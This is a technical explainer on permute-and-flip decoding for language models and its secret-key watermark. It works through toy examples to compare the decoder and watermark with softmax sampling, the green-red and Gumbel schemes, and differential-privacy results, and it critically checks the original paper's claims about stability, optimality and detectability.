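# Permute-and-flip decoding and its watermark for language model text

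## How a language model picks words, and how a watermark can be hidden in the choice

Permute-and-flip (PF) decoding is a rule for picking the next word when a language model writes text. Zhao, Li and Wang (2024) proposed it in *Permute-and-Flip* in February 2024, together with a watermark, which is a statistical pattern in the choice of words that readers cannot see but the holder of a secret key can detect. They called the decoder "optimally robust" in the title of that first version. In the final version, which came out in March 2025 and appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Zhao, Li and Wang (2025) call it "optimally stable" but keep the same definition. "Stable" is the better word because "robust" in watermarking normally describes a mark that survives editing.

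McKenna and Sheldon (2020) invented the sampling rule for differential privacy, the field that studies how to publish facts about a group of people without exposing any one of them. Their paper, which has the same main title, *Permute-and-Flip*, also proved the properties used to argue for the decoder. Zhao and colleagues later applied the rule to language models and designed the watermark.

### From scores to words

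A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its vocabulary usually has 50,000 or more. At each step, the neural network reads the text so far and gives every token a score, called a logit, which is higher for more preferred tokens. A separate and much simpler procedure, the decoder, uses the scores to choose one token and appends it to the text, and the process repeats. PF decoding and the watermarks below all operate in the decoder, so none of them requires retraining the model.

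The standard decoder is softmax sampling. It divides every logit u(y) by a number T, the temperature, and draws token y with probability

p(y) = exp(u(y)/T) / Σ exp(u(y′)/T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Take a toy vocabulary of three tokens that might follow "The cat slept on the":

| Token | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sofa | 3 | 86.7% | 66.5% | 50.6% |
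| bed | 2 | 11.7% | 24.5% | 30.7% |
| roof | 1 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 18.6% |

A higher temperature flattens the odds. Only the gaps between logits matter: adding 10 to all three would change nothing in the table.

Other decoders favor likely text more strongly. Greedy decoding always takes the top token, here "sofa". Top-k sampling samples from only the k highest-scoring tokens, so with k = 2 it could never pick "roof". Top-p sampling samples from the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Beam search extends several candidate continuations at once and returns the one with the highest total likelihood.

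A rule that sometimes writes "roof" can be useful because text that maximises likelihood tends to repeat itself, and users want variety in creative tasks anyway. A company that runs a model also has to care about speed, because every call to the network costs money, which is a drawback for beam search. It may also want a detectable mark in the output, and it may want stability, meaning that small disturbances of the logits, for example from tampered training data, should not change the token probabilities by much. Greedy decoding is very unstable because, when two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny change in the logits can move one of them from probability zero to probability one. Top-k and top-p have the same problem at their cut-offs.

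Zhao and colleagues compare the existing decoders and find that only softmax sampling is fast, varied, stable and open to watermarking all at once. However, its text has higher perplexity, meaning that a language model assigns its words lower probability on average. They wanted a decoder with the same advantages and lower perplexity.

### What a watermark detector does

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist then on leave at OpenAI, gave an early public account of the idea in November 2022, in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. He argued that most of the harmful uses of a text model that come to mind (term papers, mass propaganda, impersonation) depend on hiding the model's involvement. A mark in the text would make all of these harder.

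A company could also trace text without a watermark by storing everything its model wrote and checking texts against that record, but Aaronson worried that answering such queries would reveal how other customers had used the model. Another option is to train a classifier to tell human prose from machine prose. Aaronson objected in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2023) that language models are built to predict what a person would write, so the two become harder to tell apart as models improve.

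Wang (2025), in *Lecture 14 Watermarking GenAI (Part 2)*, writes a watermarking scheme as two procedures. "Watermark" takes a model and returns a modified model and a key. "Detect" takes the key and a suspect text and returns 1 for watermarked or 0 for not. In the schemes below, the detector needs neither the prompt nor the model. It uses the key to compute a number for each token in the text, adds these numbers to get a test score, and compares the score with a threshold.

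The key is an input to a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone who lacks the key. Publishing the key would let anyone run the detector, but Aaronson saw two drawbacks. A cheat could keep altering a text until the detector no longer flagged it, and a forger could add the watermark to text the model did not generate.

A detector makes a false positive when it flags a text with no watermark, and a false negative when it misses a text that has one. The false positive rate is the share of unwatermarked texts it flags, and the true positive rate is the share of watermarked texts it catches. Raising the threshold lowers both rates, so a true positive rate means little unless it is reported with the false positive rate. False positives are usually more serious, because at a rate of 1%, a university that checked 10,000 honest essays would wrongly accuse about 100 students.

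No scheme of this kind can mark a text in which the model has no real choice, such as Aaronson's example of a list of the first 200 prime numbers. The usual measure of choice is entropy, the uncertainty about the next token, and every watermark here depends on it.

### The green-red watermark

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, put the mark into the logits. To produce each token, their method goes through four steps:

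1. Compute a hash of the preceding token (a scrambled number that depends only on that token) and use it to start a random number generator.
2. With that generator, split the vocabulary at random into a green list, which holds a fraction γ of the tokens, and a red list with the rest.
3. Add a constant δ to the logit of every green token.
4. Apply softmax to the altered logits and sample as usual.

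Suppose that in the toy example at T = 1 "bed" is green, the other two words are red, and δ is 2. The logit of "bed" rises from 2 to 4 and its probability from 24.5% to 70.5%, while "sofa" falls to 26%. If the model had instead been nearly certain of "sofa", with a logit of 10, the same boost to "bed" would have left "sofa" above 99%. The rule is designed to leave near-certain choices almost unchanged. Kirchenbauer and colleagues began with a harder rule that banned red tokens outright, but it failed on pairs such as "Barack Obama", where the only sensible next word would be banned in half of all random splits.

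*Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) treats the boost as a shift of −δ/T, 0 or +δ/T in a token's logit, depending on the colours of the token and its competitors. The size of the shift is fixed, but its effect varies and is almost nil when one token is already almost certain to be chosen.

To detect the mark, one rebuilds the green list for each position from the token before it and counts the green tokens. Text by someone who knows nothing of the lists should hit green about a fraction γ of the time. For a text of N tokens with G green ones, the test score is

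z = (G − γN) / √(Nγ(1 − γ)),

the excess of green tokens measured in standard deviations. A threshold of z = 4 gives a false positive rate of about 3 in 100,000. In one example from the paper, with γ at a quarter, a passage of 36 tokens should by chance contain 9 green ones and contains 28. The odds of that happening by luck are about 6 in 100 trillion.

Those odds assume that the colours are independent, like coin tosses, but repeated phrases break that assumption. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", it is green every time, so a human-written article about the former president could contain many green tokens without being watermarked. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore count each repeated pair only once.

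Anyone who knows the hash can run the detector for the basic scheme. For a private version, Kirchenbauer and colleagues replace the hash with a pseudorandom function of the last h tokens and a secret key. If h = 1, an attacker could work out many of the lists from word frequencies. Raising h to 5 makes this impractical, but a single edited token then scrambles the lists for the next five tokens, which makes the watermark easier to destroy. They suggest 2 or 3 as a compromise.

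The method works by changing the model's probabilities, whatever the settings. The change is negligible when one word already has nearly all the probability. When there are a few good options and some poor ones, the boost sometimes pushes the model towards a poor one, which raises perplexity. A larger δ makes the watermark stronger but distorts the probabilities more.

### The Gumbel watermark

Aaronson's scheme avoids this problem by leaving the probabilities alone. Softmax sampling already uses random numbers, and the scheme makes them reproducible. In the 2022 lecture, Aaronson described choosing each token pseudorandomly with a key known only to OpenAI, and in the April 2023 AXRP interview gave the exact rule. Zhao and colleagues cite Aaronson's August 2023 talk on watermarking at the Simons Institute in Berkeley as their source for the scheme. Aaronson links to the talk in *Palate cleanser*.

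The scheme depends on an old fact about softmax sampling, the Gumbel-max trick. Draw for every token y a random number r(y), uniform between 0 and 1. Turn it into G(y) = −log(−log r(y)), which statisticians call Gumbel noise. Then pick the token with the largest value of

u(y)/T + G(y).

In the toy example at T = 1, suppose the draws are 0.60 for "sofa", 0.90 for "bed" and 0.70 for "roof". The noise values are then 0.67, 2.25 and 1.03, which bring the totals to 3.67, 4.25 and 2.03, so "bed" wins. Over many fresh draws, "bed" would win 24.5% of the time, which is exactly its softmax probability.

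A short argument explains why this rule picks each token with its softmax probability. Aaronson's version of the rule picks the token with the largest r^(1/p), where p is the token's softmax probability. Taking logarithms twice turns this into the rule above. It is also equivalent to picking the token with the smallest (−log r)/p. The quantity −log r behaves like the random waiting time until an alarm clock rings, and dividing it by p makes the clock ring at rate p. When several independent clocks run at rates that add up to 1, the chance that a particular one rings first equals its rate.

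So far this is ordinary sampling. To add the watermark, the generator computes r(y) with a pseudorandom function of the key, the preceding few tokens and the candidate y. Aaronson used windows of five tokens, counting the candidate. The detector later recomputes r for each token in the text and adds up −log(1 − r). In a text written without the key, r is uniform and each term averages 1. In watermarked text, the chosen tokens tend to have r close to 1, where −log(1 − r) is large. For example, "bed" above, with r = 0.90, contributes 2.30. The detector no longer has the prompt or the probabilities p, but it can compute the sum without them.

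Researchers call such a watermark distortion-free because it leaves the probabilities of the underlying decoder unchanged, though they appear unchanged only to someone who cannot tell the pseudorandom numbers from random ones. Once the key is fixed, the same preceding tokens and the same logits always lead to the same choice, so a user who repeats a prompt may get the same answer. Aaronson suggested mixing in some true randomness, though this weakens the watermark.

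Because the score is a sum over short windows, the mark survives a few inserted or deleted words. Translation removes it, so a student could evade detection by asking for the essay in French and running it through a translation program. Aaronson recounted in *Theory and AI Alignment* in December 2025 that OpenAI built a prototype but never deployed the scheme, partly because it worried that customers would leave for a competitor without a watermark. Google DeepMind put something very similar into its Gemini models under the name SynthID, though Aaronson complains that the company has restricted access to the detector.

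### The selection problem in differential privacy

PF decoding grew out of a problem in data privacy. In an example from McKenna and Sheldon, a health agency wants to announce the most common medical condition in a private database. Each condition's score is the number of patients who have it. If two conditions are tied except for one patient, announcing the winner reveals that patient's diagnosis to anyone who knows the rest of the data. Differential privacy therefore requires a randomised choice. When two databases differ in one person's data, the probability of any answer may differ between them by at most a factor of exp(ε), where a small ε means strong privacy. The selection problem is to pick an item with as high a score as possible within that limit.

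The classic solution is the exponential mechanism, which picks item r with probability proportional to exp(εq/2Δ), where q is the item's score and Δ is the most by which one person can change any score. If the scores are logits and T = 2Δ/ε, this is softmax sampling. The factor of 2 is there because, in the worst case, one person raises one item's score by Δ and lowers all the others by Δ, which changes the gap between them by 2Δ.

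The Gumbel-max trick, which adds Gumbel noise to the scores and takes the largest, is equivalent to the exponential mechanism, as Ding, Kifer and colleagues explain in *The Permute-and-Flip Mechanism is Identical to Report-Noisy-Max with Exponential Noise* (2021). Aaronson's watermark is therefore in effect the exponential mechanism with a key. McKenna and Sheldon's permute-and-flip meets the same privacy limit with an expected score at least as high. Ding and colleagues proved that it also amounts to taking the largest noisy score, but with exponential noise instead of Gumbel noise.

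## What is proved about permute-and-flip decoding

At each step, PF decoding puts the whole vocabulary in random order and goes through it one token at a time. It accepts token y with probability

a(y) = exp((u(y) − u*)/T),

where u* is the top logit, and the first token it accepts becomes the next word. The top token has a = 1, so the search ends there at the latest.

Take "The cat slept on the" again and subtract 1 from every logit, which changes nothing. "Sofa" now has logit 2, "bed" 1 and "roof" 0, and at T = 1 their acceptance probabilities are 1, 0.368 and 0.135. The tokens can come in six orders, all equally likely:

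| Order | sofa | bed | roof |
|---|---|---|---|
| sofa, bed, roof | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| sofa, roof, bed | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| bed, sofa, roof | 0.632 | 0.368 | 0 |
| bed, roof, sofa | 0.547 | 0.368 | 0.086 |
| roof, sofa, bed | 0.865 | 0 | 0.135 |
| roof, bed, sofa | 0.547 | 0.318 | 0.135 |
| **PF (average)** | **0.765** | **0.176** | **0.059** |
| Softmax | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |

In the last order, for example, the decoder picks "roof" with probability 0.135. If it doesn't, it picks "bed" with probability 0.368, so the overall probability of "bed" is 0.865 × 0.368 = 0.318. The remaining probability, 0.547, goes to "sofa".

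Softmax sampling can use the same coin flips. The sampler draws a token at random and accepts it with probability a(y). If the token is rejected, the sampler puts it back and draws again. This gives exactly the softmax probabilities. PF differs only in that a rejected token stays out. Under softmax, "roof" can be rejected and then be drawn again before "sofa" comes up. PF removes that second chance, so it favors the top token more than softmax does.

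For a larger vocabulary there are too many orders to list, but a short formula covers them all. Shuffling the tokens is equivalent to giving each one a random arrival time between 0 and 1. A token that arrives at time x wins if its own coin succeeds and no other token has both arrived earlier and succeeded. Token y′ spoils its chances in this way with probability x·a(y′), so

P(y) = a(y) ∫₀¹ ∏ (1 − x·a(y′)) dx,

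where the product runs over all the other tokens. For "bed" this gives 0.368 × 0.477 = 0.176, as in the table. Zhao and colleagues derive an equivalent integral. Softmax has a much simpler formula, and this is a small practical cost of PF: the exact method of McKenna and Sheldon for computing all the probabilities takes a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of candidates. Drawing a token needs only one pass through the list.

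### The same rule with exponential noise

The coin flips can be replaced by noise. Draw for each token a number E(y) from the exponential distribution, which is never negative and exceeds x with probability exp(−x). Then pick the token with the largest value of

u(y)/T + E(y).

Ding and colleagues give a short proof that this is PF decoding. It compares each token's noisy score with u*/T, the top token's score before noise. Token y's noisy score reaches u*/T when its noise is at least (u* − u(y))/T. This happens with probability exp((u(y) − u*)/T), which is also the probability that PF decoding accepts y when it flips y's coin. The top token always reaches u*/T because its noise cannot be negative.

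Several tokens may clear the bar. PF takes whichever of them comes first in a random order, so each has the same chance, while the noise rule takes the one with the highest total. The two rules give the same probabilities because exponential noise is memoryless. Once a token has cleared the bar, the amount by which it overshoots has the same distribution however far below the bar it started. Suppose the noise is 0.3 for "sofa", 1.4 for "bed" and 0.5 for "roof". The totals are 2.3, 2.4 and 0.5, so "sofa" and "bed" clear the bar at 2 and the noise rule picks "bed". Over many draws in which only those two clear the bar, each would be picked half the time.

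Adding exponential noise and taking the maximum was already a textbook privacy mechanism, so McKenna and Sheldon had found a new description of an old rule and identified its advantages. Ding and colleagues note that some sources had confused this noise-adding mechanism with the exponential mechanism. Describing the rule in terms of noise matters for language models because a watermark can be hidden in the noise.

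### Stability and the five results

Zhao and colleagues call a decoder L-stable if the following holds for every prompt and every text so far. Change the logits from u to ũ, moving none of them by more than δ. Then for every token y,

|log(P_ũ(y) / P_u(y))| ≤ Lδ.

A smaller L means a more stable decoder. With L = 2 and δ = 0.1, no token's probability can rise or fall by more than a factor of exp(0.2), or about 1.22. This is the differential privacy condition applied to changes in the logits instead of changes in a database.

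Their main theorem about the decoder collects five results, all from McKenna and Sheldon:

1. PF decoding is (2/T)-stable, the same as softmax sampling.
2. Its expected logit is at most T log|V| below the top logit, where |V| is the size of the vocabulary.
3. At the same temperature, its expected logit is never lower than that of softmax.
4. Its suboptimality, the expected shortfall from the top logit, can be as little as half that of softmax.
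5. It is Pareto optimal: a (2/T)-stable decoder that has a higher expected logit on some input must have a lower one on another.

The bound T log|V| is loose. For 50,000 tokens at T = 1, it allows an average shortfall of 10.8, and softmax satisfies it too. The comparison with softmax at equal temperature is much more informative. McKenna and Sheldon prove a stronger form of it than the theorem states. They show that, for any amount t, PF is no more likely than softmax to fall short of the top score by t or more. In the toy example, the average shortfall is 0.29 for PF and 0.42 for softmax.

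These results concern a single step. A higher expected logit at that step means a less surprising token on average, since a token's log-probability is its logit minus a constant. But after a few words the two decoders have usually produced different texts, so their logits differ, and no theorem compares them from then on. Whether perplexity is lower over a whole text therefore has to be measured experimentally.

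### Where the advantage comes from

The reason for the advantage is easiest to see with two tokens whose logits are a gap Δ apart. PF picks the worse one only if it comes first and its coin succeeds, which has probability

½ exp(−Δ/T).

Softmax picks it with probability 1/(1 + exp(Δ/T)), which is always larger.

With two tokens, no decoder that is as stable as PF and treats tied tokens alike can give the worse token a lower probability than PF does. Such a decoder must give each token probability ½ at a tie. Raising one logit by Δ/2 and lowering the other by Δ/2 creates a gap of Δ. A (2/T)-stable decoder can then reduce the worse token's probability by a factor of at most exp(Δ/T), to ½ exp(−Δ/T). PF reaches this limit, while softmax gives the worse token a higher probability.

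McKenna and Sheldon found the rule by applying this reasoning to any number of items. To put as little probability as possible on inferior items, they made the privacy limits on those items hold with equality and gave the remaining probability to the best item. The resulting recurrence takes exponential time to compute directly, but shuffling the items and flipping coins produces probabilities that satisfy it.

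At Δ = 3 and T = 1, PF picks the worse token 2.5% of the time and softmax 4.7%. Although PF's error is nearly half of softmax's, softmax can match it by lowering its temperature by only about a fifth, to T = 0.82, which raises its L from 2 to 2.45. McKenna and Sheldon found a similar pattern in private data. In one dataset with 1,024 candidates, the exponential mechanism's error was 1.84 times that of permute-and-flip for finding the most common value and 1.93 times for finding the median, but it needed only 1.27 and 1.19 times the privacy budget ε, respectively, to match permute-and-flip.

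With two tokens, the ratio of the errors under PF is 2/(1 + exp(−Δ/T)), which approaches 2 as the gap Δ grows but stays below 2 for any finite gap. McKenna and Sheldon never saw a ratio above 2 and left open whether one is possible.

The advantage of PF also depends on the size of the vocabulary. They calculate the errors in the worst case for both mechanisms, where one item is best and all the others are equally poor. If the quality of the poor items stays fixed and their number grows, the advantage disappears, because softmax hardly ever draws the same poor item twice. A vocabulary of 50,000 does not by itself remove the advantage, which depends on the combined probability of the poor tokens. By their formulas, softmax's error is about 1.9 times PF's when softmax would pick the top token 91% of the time, 1.36 times when it would do so half the time, and 1.01 times when it would do so 9%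 of the time. In this family of cases, PF therefore gives the largest relative improvement where the model is already fairly sure of the next word.

### How optimal is it?

The abstract of the ICLR paper describes PF's quality-stability tradeoff as "never worse than any other decoder". Pareto optimality is a weaker property, which rules out only a decoder that does better than PF in some cases and worse in none. It allows, for example, a decoder that adds 1 to the logit of "sofa" wherever it appears and then runs PF. This decoder is exactly as stable as PF because the bonus never changes. In the toy example it picks "sofa" 91% of the time instead of 76.5%, so it beats PF there, but it does worse whenever "sofa" is a bad choice.

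The cited proof also covers fewer cases than the theorem. Zhao and colleagues state the theorem for any (2/T)-stable decoder, but McKenna and Sheldon's proposition covers only "regular" mechanisms, and only scores on a grid with steps of twice the largest change that one person can cause. A mechanism is regular if its probabilities depend on the items' scores and not their labels, adding a constant to all scores changes nothing, and an item never becomes less likely when its score rises and the others fall. The proof therefore does not establish the theorem for every (2/T)-stable decoder, though the theorem may well be true and regularity is a reasonable requirement for a decoder.

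McKenna and Sheldon point out that many mechanisms are Pareto optimal, so they looked for a better reason to prefer permute-and-flip. They proved that when ε is at least log((3 + √5)/2), about 0.96, no regular mechanism has a lower expected error than permute-and-flip, averaged over all score vectors on the grid down to some fixed depth. For smaller ε, they solved small cases by computer and found that permute-and-flip was within about 1% of the best possible.

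This is the strongest argument for the rule, though it applies only partly to language models. In decoding, the grid has steps of εT, so at T = 1 the theorem averages over logits spaced at least 0.96 apart. It also weights every vector on the grid equally, while a language model produces some patterns of logits more often than others.

Later work on private selection shows that such theorems still leave room for better mechanisms. Munilla Garrido and Matthes (2022), in *Exponential Randomized Response*, present a mechanism that beats permute-and-flip by much more than a factor of two in what they consider reasonably common cases and does worse in niche ones. Yamamoto and Shibuya (2024), in *Differentially Private Selection using Smooth Sensitivity*, get higher accuracy by also using information that permute-and-flip ignores, namely how sensitive the scores are for the particular dataset.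 The theoretical gain of permute-and-flip also does not always appear in experiments. *A Joint Exponential Mechanism For Differentially Private Top-k* (2022) builds a permute-and-flip version of a method for choosing several items at once and finds no significant difference from the exponential version on any of its datasets.

### Why greedy, top-k and top-p are not stable

A decoder is unstable for every L if some change raises a token's probability from zero to a positive number, because the ratio is then infinite.

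For greedy decoding, compare the logits [0, −1] and [−1, 0]. No logit moves by more than 1, but the second token goes from never chosen to always chosen. (Zhao and colleagues use [0, −1] and [1, 0], which does not work because the first token is on top both times.)

Top-k with k = 2 excludes the third token when the logits are [0, −1, −2] but keeps it when they are [0, −2, −1]. The same happens with top-p at T = 1 and p = 0.9. The first set of logits gives softmax probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, so the top two tokens reach 0.910 and the third is excluded. The second set swaps the last two probabilities, so the third token is kept. The paper uses this pair with p = 0.95, but the probabilities it gives, 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, belong to other logits. With the correct probabilities, p = 0.95 would keep all three tokens.

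Zhao and colleagues suggest using PF wherever softmax is used, including inside top-p sampling. PF can be combined with top-p, but the cut-off again lets a token's probability jump from zero, so the combination has no stability guarantee.

Small shifts in the logits occur even without an attacker. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) compares runs of the same model at different numerical precisions. In its analysis, rounding typically shifts a logit by about 0.026, and the greedy choice may flip only where the top two tokens' logits are about that close. If no logit moved by more than 0.026, each token's probability under PF or softmax at T = 1 would change by at most about 5%.

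### What stability buys over a whole text

The guarantee applies to each token separately, so the bound for a whole text is the product of the per-token bounds. With δ = 0.01 and T = 1, each token's probability can change by a factor of at most exp(0.02). Over 200 tokens the bound grows to exp(4), so a disturbance too small to notice at any one step could make a particular text up to about 55 times more or less likely.

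This worst case requires every token to move by the full amount in the same direction, which is rare in text that the model actually writes. Here softmax has an advantage that the definition of L-stability misses. Moving the logits by at most δ changes the log-probabilities of different tokens by different amounts, and under softmax those amounts always lie within 2δ/T of each other. Under PF they can be further apart. Take two tokens at T = 1 and close the gap between them from 1 to 0, with δ = 0.5:

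| | Change in log-probability, worse token | Change, better token | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | +0.62 | −0.38 | 1.00 |
| PF | +1.00 | −0.49 | 1.49 |

Neither decoder exceeds the limit of 1 on any single change, so both are 2-stable. But permute-and-flip has the larger spread. For small changes near a tie, its spread approaches 4δ/T, the maximum for a (2/T)-stable decoder.

Privacy researchers call the softmax property bounded range, and it matters when someone runs a mechanism many times. In *Optimal Differential Privacy Composition for Exponential Mechanisms and the Cost of Adaptivity*, Dong, Durfee and Rogers (2019) calculated how privacy loss builds up over repeated uses of the exponential mechanism. For the same total loss, their analysis allows about four times as many uses as the best general bound if the analyst fixes them all in advance, and about three times as many in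 some settings if each use may depend on earlier results. Generating text is an example of the second case, because each token changes the logits for the next.

Rogers and Steinke (2021), in *A Better Privacy Analysis of the Exponential Mechanism*, give a simpler version using concentrated differential privacy, a measure that limits how often large changes occur in the outputs a mechanism produces. Each step adds ε²/8 to the total privacy loss under this measure for the exponential mechanism, and ε²/2 for a general mechanism with the same ε. Rogers and Steinke state that permute-and-flip does not share the ε²/8 figure.

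In decoding, ε is 2δ/T. For the 200 tokens above, these bounds imply that at least 999 in 1,000 texts generated with softmax are no more than 1.7 times as likely under the original logits as under the disturbed ones. For PF the factor is 3.0. Both factors are far below 55, and softmax has the better guarantee.

This weakens the case for calling PF "optimally stable". PF gets more quality than softmax from the same guarantee if the aim is to limit the change in every single token's probability. But softmax gets more quality if the aim is to limit the drift of whole texts, because the bounds of Rogers and Steinke let it run at half the temperature of PF for the same guarantee. For example, with two tokens whose logits differ by 3, softmax at T = 0.5 picks the worse one 0.25% of the time, against 2.5% for PF at T = 1.

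Zhao and colleagues also suggest that PF would make jailbreaking, which means getting a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse, "significantly harder" for an attacker who can adjust the logits. The argument rests on the (2/T) bound, which softmax sampling also has, so it may be a reason to avoid greedy or top-k decoding but gives PF no advantage over the standard decoder. The bound also allows large changes in probability when the attacker can make large adjustments. At T = 1, moving logits by 2 can multiply a token's probability by as much as 55 in a single step. The paper reports no experiment on jailbreaking.

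## What is proved about the watermark

PF decoding adds exponential noise to u(y)/T for each token y and picks the token with the largest sum. Zhao and colleagues turn this into a watermark by computing the noise from a secret key, so anyone with the key can recompute the noise and compare it with the text.

### Embedding and detection

To produce each token, the generator goes through three steps:

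1. It feeds the key and the last m tokens into a pseudorandom function.
2. The function returns a number r(y) between 0 and 1 for every token y in the vocabulary.
3. The generator picks the token with the largest value of u(y)/T − log r(y).

The term −log r(y) is exponential noise, because it exceeds x exactly when r(y) is below exp(−x), which has probability exp(−x). In "The cat slept on the", suppose r is 0.741 for "sofa", 0.247 for "bed" and 0.607 for "roof". The noise values are then 0.3, 1.4 and 0.5, as in the earlier example, and "bed" beats "sofa" by 2.4 to 2.3. A small r helps a token win, so the tokens of a watermarked text tend to have small values of r. (In the Gumbel scheme they tend to have values close to 1.)

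The detector needs the text, the key and the value of m. For each token after the first m, the detector recomputes r from the preceding m tokens and adds −log r to the test score, which is 1.4 for "bed". As in the other schemes, the detector needs neither the prompt nor the model.

Replacing one token changes its own score and the scores of the next m tokens, which then look like those of ordinary text. Zhao and colleagues use m = 8 in most of their experiments, so replacing one token changes nine scores.

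### The threshold

If someone writes a text without access to the key or to anything written with it, each r is effectively a uniform random number, and −log r has an average of 1. A text of n tokens has N = n − m scored tokens, so its expected score is N. If the token scores are also independent, their sum follows the Gamma(N, 1) distribution, which has standard deviation √N. For a false positive rate of α, the detector sets its threshold at the value that this sum exceeds with probability α.

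For 200 scored tokens and a false positive rate of 1%, the threshold is about 234, or 1.17 per token. Lowering the rate to one in a million raises the threshold only to about 275.

This guarantee holds for each text separately because the randomness comes from the key, not the text. A share α of all possible keys would flag any given text, whatever its language or style. Trained classifiers have no such guarantee, and Zhao and colleagues cite evidence that these classifiers are biased against non-native writers of English.

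The proof also requires that no sequence of m tokens occurs twice in the text, because repeated phrases make the scores dependent, as they do for the green-red watermark. In an extreme case, 200 scored tokens consist of 100 different scores that each appear twice. The average total is still 200, but the chance of exceeding 234 rises from 1% to about 5%. The paper's detection algorithm does not prevent this, because it sums the scores at every position.

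The remedy is again to count each combination of context and token once and to use the number of distinct combinations as N. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) does this for a watermark that Meta built on the Gumbel scheme, whose scores follow the same Gamma distribution in ordinary text. In tests on a million Wikipedia passages, the detectors' false positive rates matched the theory closely down to about 1 in 10,000.

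### How the score depends on entropy

In watermarked text, a token y wins with the number r if every rival y′ has a number above r·a(y′)/a(y), where a is the acceptance probability from the coin-flip version of PF. Multiplying these chances together and averaging −log r gives the expected score at one position:

Σ ∫₀^a(y) (−log r) ∏ (1 − r·a(y′)/a(y)) dr,

where the sum runs over all tokens y and the product over the rivals of each. Zhao and colleagues prove this formula and work it out for some simple cases.

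If the model chooses evenly among k tokens and gives the rest zero probability, the expected score is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k. For k = 10 this is 2.93. Twenty such tokens have an expected total of about 59, far above the 1% threshold of about 32 for 20 tokens. An even choice among all 32,000 tokens of Llama's vocabulary would have an expected score of about 10.95. If k = 1, the token is forced and its expected score is 1, the same as in ordinary text.

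Forced tokens also make the signal from other tokens harder to detect, because each adds random variation to the sum. If the same 20 ten-way choices appear in a text with 480 forced tokens, the average score is about 539 and the threshold is about 553, so the detector misses the text more often than not. It can't exclude the forced tokens because it can't identify them.

Sander and colleagues address this by running a small language model over the text to estimate the entropy at each position, then giving uncertain positions more weight. In their tests, this lowered the median probability that an unwatermarked text would score as high as a watermarked one, from about 1 in 60,000 to 1 in 1.6 million. The drawback is that the detector needs a model again, although it can be much smaller than the one that wrote the text.

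Most real choices are neither even nor forced. With two tokens whose logits are Δ apart, the expected score is

1 + ½ exp(−Δ/T)(1 + Δ/T).

At Δ = 3 and T = 1 this is 1.0996, so the detectability, the excess over ordinary text, is about 0.100 per token. Most of that excess comes from the 2.5% of cases where the worse token wins. It wins only when its r is very small, so its average score when it wins is 4.5, compared with 1.01 for the better token.

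If every choice in a text were like this, the average score would reach the 1% threshold at about 575 tokens. At that length the detector would miss about half of watermarked texts, because about half score below average. The theorem gives only the average score, not the miss rate, which also depends on how widely scores vary. In this two-token case the standard deviation is about 1.15 per token, and a normal approximation suggests that detecting 99% of watermarked texts would take about 2,500 tokens.

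### Comparison with the Gumbel watermark

An even choice among k tokens gives the Gumbel watermark exactly the same expected score as PF. For two unequal tokens with Δ = 3 the results differ:

| Watermark | T | Worse token chosen | Detectability per token | Tokens for the average to reach the 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | 1 | 4.7% | 0.156 | about 240 |
| PF | 1 | 2.5% | 0.100 | about 575 |
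| PF | 1.27 | 4.7% | 0.159 | about 230 |

At equal temperature, the Gumbel watermark is much easier to detect than the PF watermark because PF picks the top token more often, which leaves less randomness to carry the mark. Zhao and colleagues argue that it is fairer to compare them at equal suboptimality, which requires raising PF's temperature to 1.27. PF then scores slightly higher, and its stability constant L falls from 2 to 1.57.

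The advantage is small. With two tokens, equal suboptimality means that both decoders choose the worse token equally often, so the advantage of 0.003 comes only from the different noise. By the paper's formulas, the advantage is at most about 0.007 per token for any choice between two tokens.

Zhao and colleagues show this advantage only numerically and for two tokens, but it extends to any vocabulary. *A Unified Framework for LLM Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2026) uses the argument below to prove a more general theorem, though it does not mention PF. In both schemes, the detector's score for each candidate token y is an independent exponential random number s(y) before the choice is made. PF always picks the token with the largest u(y)/T + s(y), so no other rule can achieve a higher average of that sum. Therefore, if the Gumbel scheme has the same average logit as PF, its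 average score cannot be higher.

The argument doesn't establish how much detectability PF gains. For "sofa", "bed" and "roof", the Gumbel watermark at T = 1 has a detectability of 0.640. PF has the same suboptimality at T = 1.40, where its detectability is 0.648, just over 1% higher. Like the theorems about the decoder, the argument covers only a single step.

### Why the green-red watermark needs a different comparison

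The detectability of the PF and Gumbel watermarks depends on how random their decoders already are. Raising δ, the boost to green tokens, can make the green-red watermark more detectable, but it also changes the model's probabilities. The green-red watermark's detectability therefore means little unless the resulting loss of quality is also considered.

The two-token case shows the exchange. Suppose that Δ = 3 and that each token is green with probability ½, independently of the other. The table gives detectability in standard deviations of the score that one ordinary token receives, so that the two kinds of score are comparable:

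| Watermark | Worse token chosen | Detectability per token |
|---|---|---|
| Green-red, T = 1, δ = 2 | 9.3% | 0.13 |
| PF, T = 1.78 | 9.3% | 0.25 |
| Green-red, T = 1, δ = 4 | 20.7% | 0.37 |
| PF, T = 3.40 | 20.7% | 0.39 |

Without a watermark, softmax at T = 1 would choose the worse token 4.7% of the time. PF does better than green-red at both levels of quality, but only slightly at the lower one, where both choose the worse token 20.7% of the time. Two settings of a toy example are not enough to rank the schemes in general. Comparing them on real text requires varying the settings of each and plotting detection against perplexity. Zhao and colleagues also suggest combining the two by sampling from the boosted logits with PF, but leave this to future work.

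### What "does not change the distribution" covers

The abstract of the ICLR paper states that the watermark "does not change the distribution to sample", meaning the distribution of PF decoding. A provider that uses softmax sampling would first have to switch to PF decoding, which in the toy example raises the probability of "sofa" from 66.5% to 76.5% even without the watermark. Sander and colleagues list PF among the schemes that leave the model's probabilities unchanged, but this is true only if those probabilities are the ones PF decoding produces. The Gumbel watermark doesn't require a change of decoder, which matters to a company that has tuned its model around softmax sampling.

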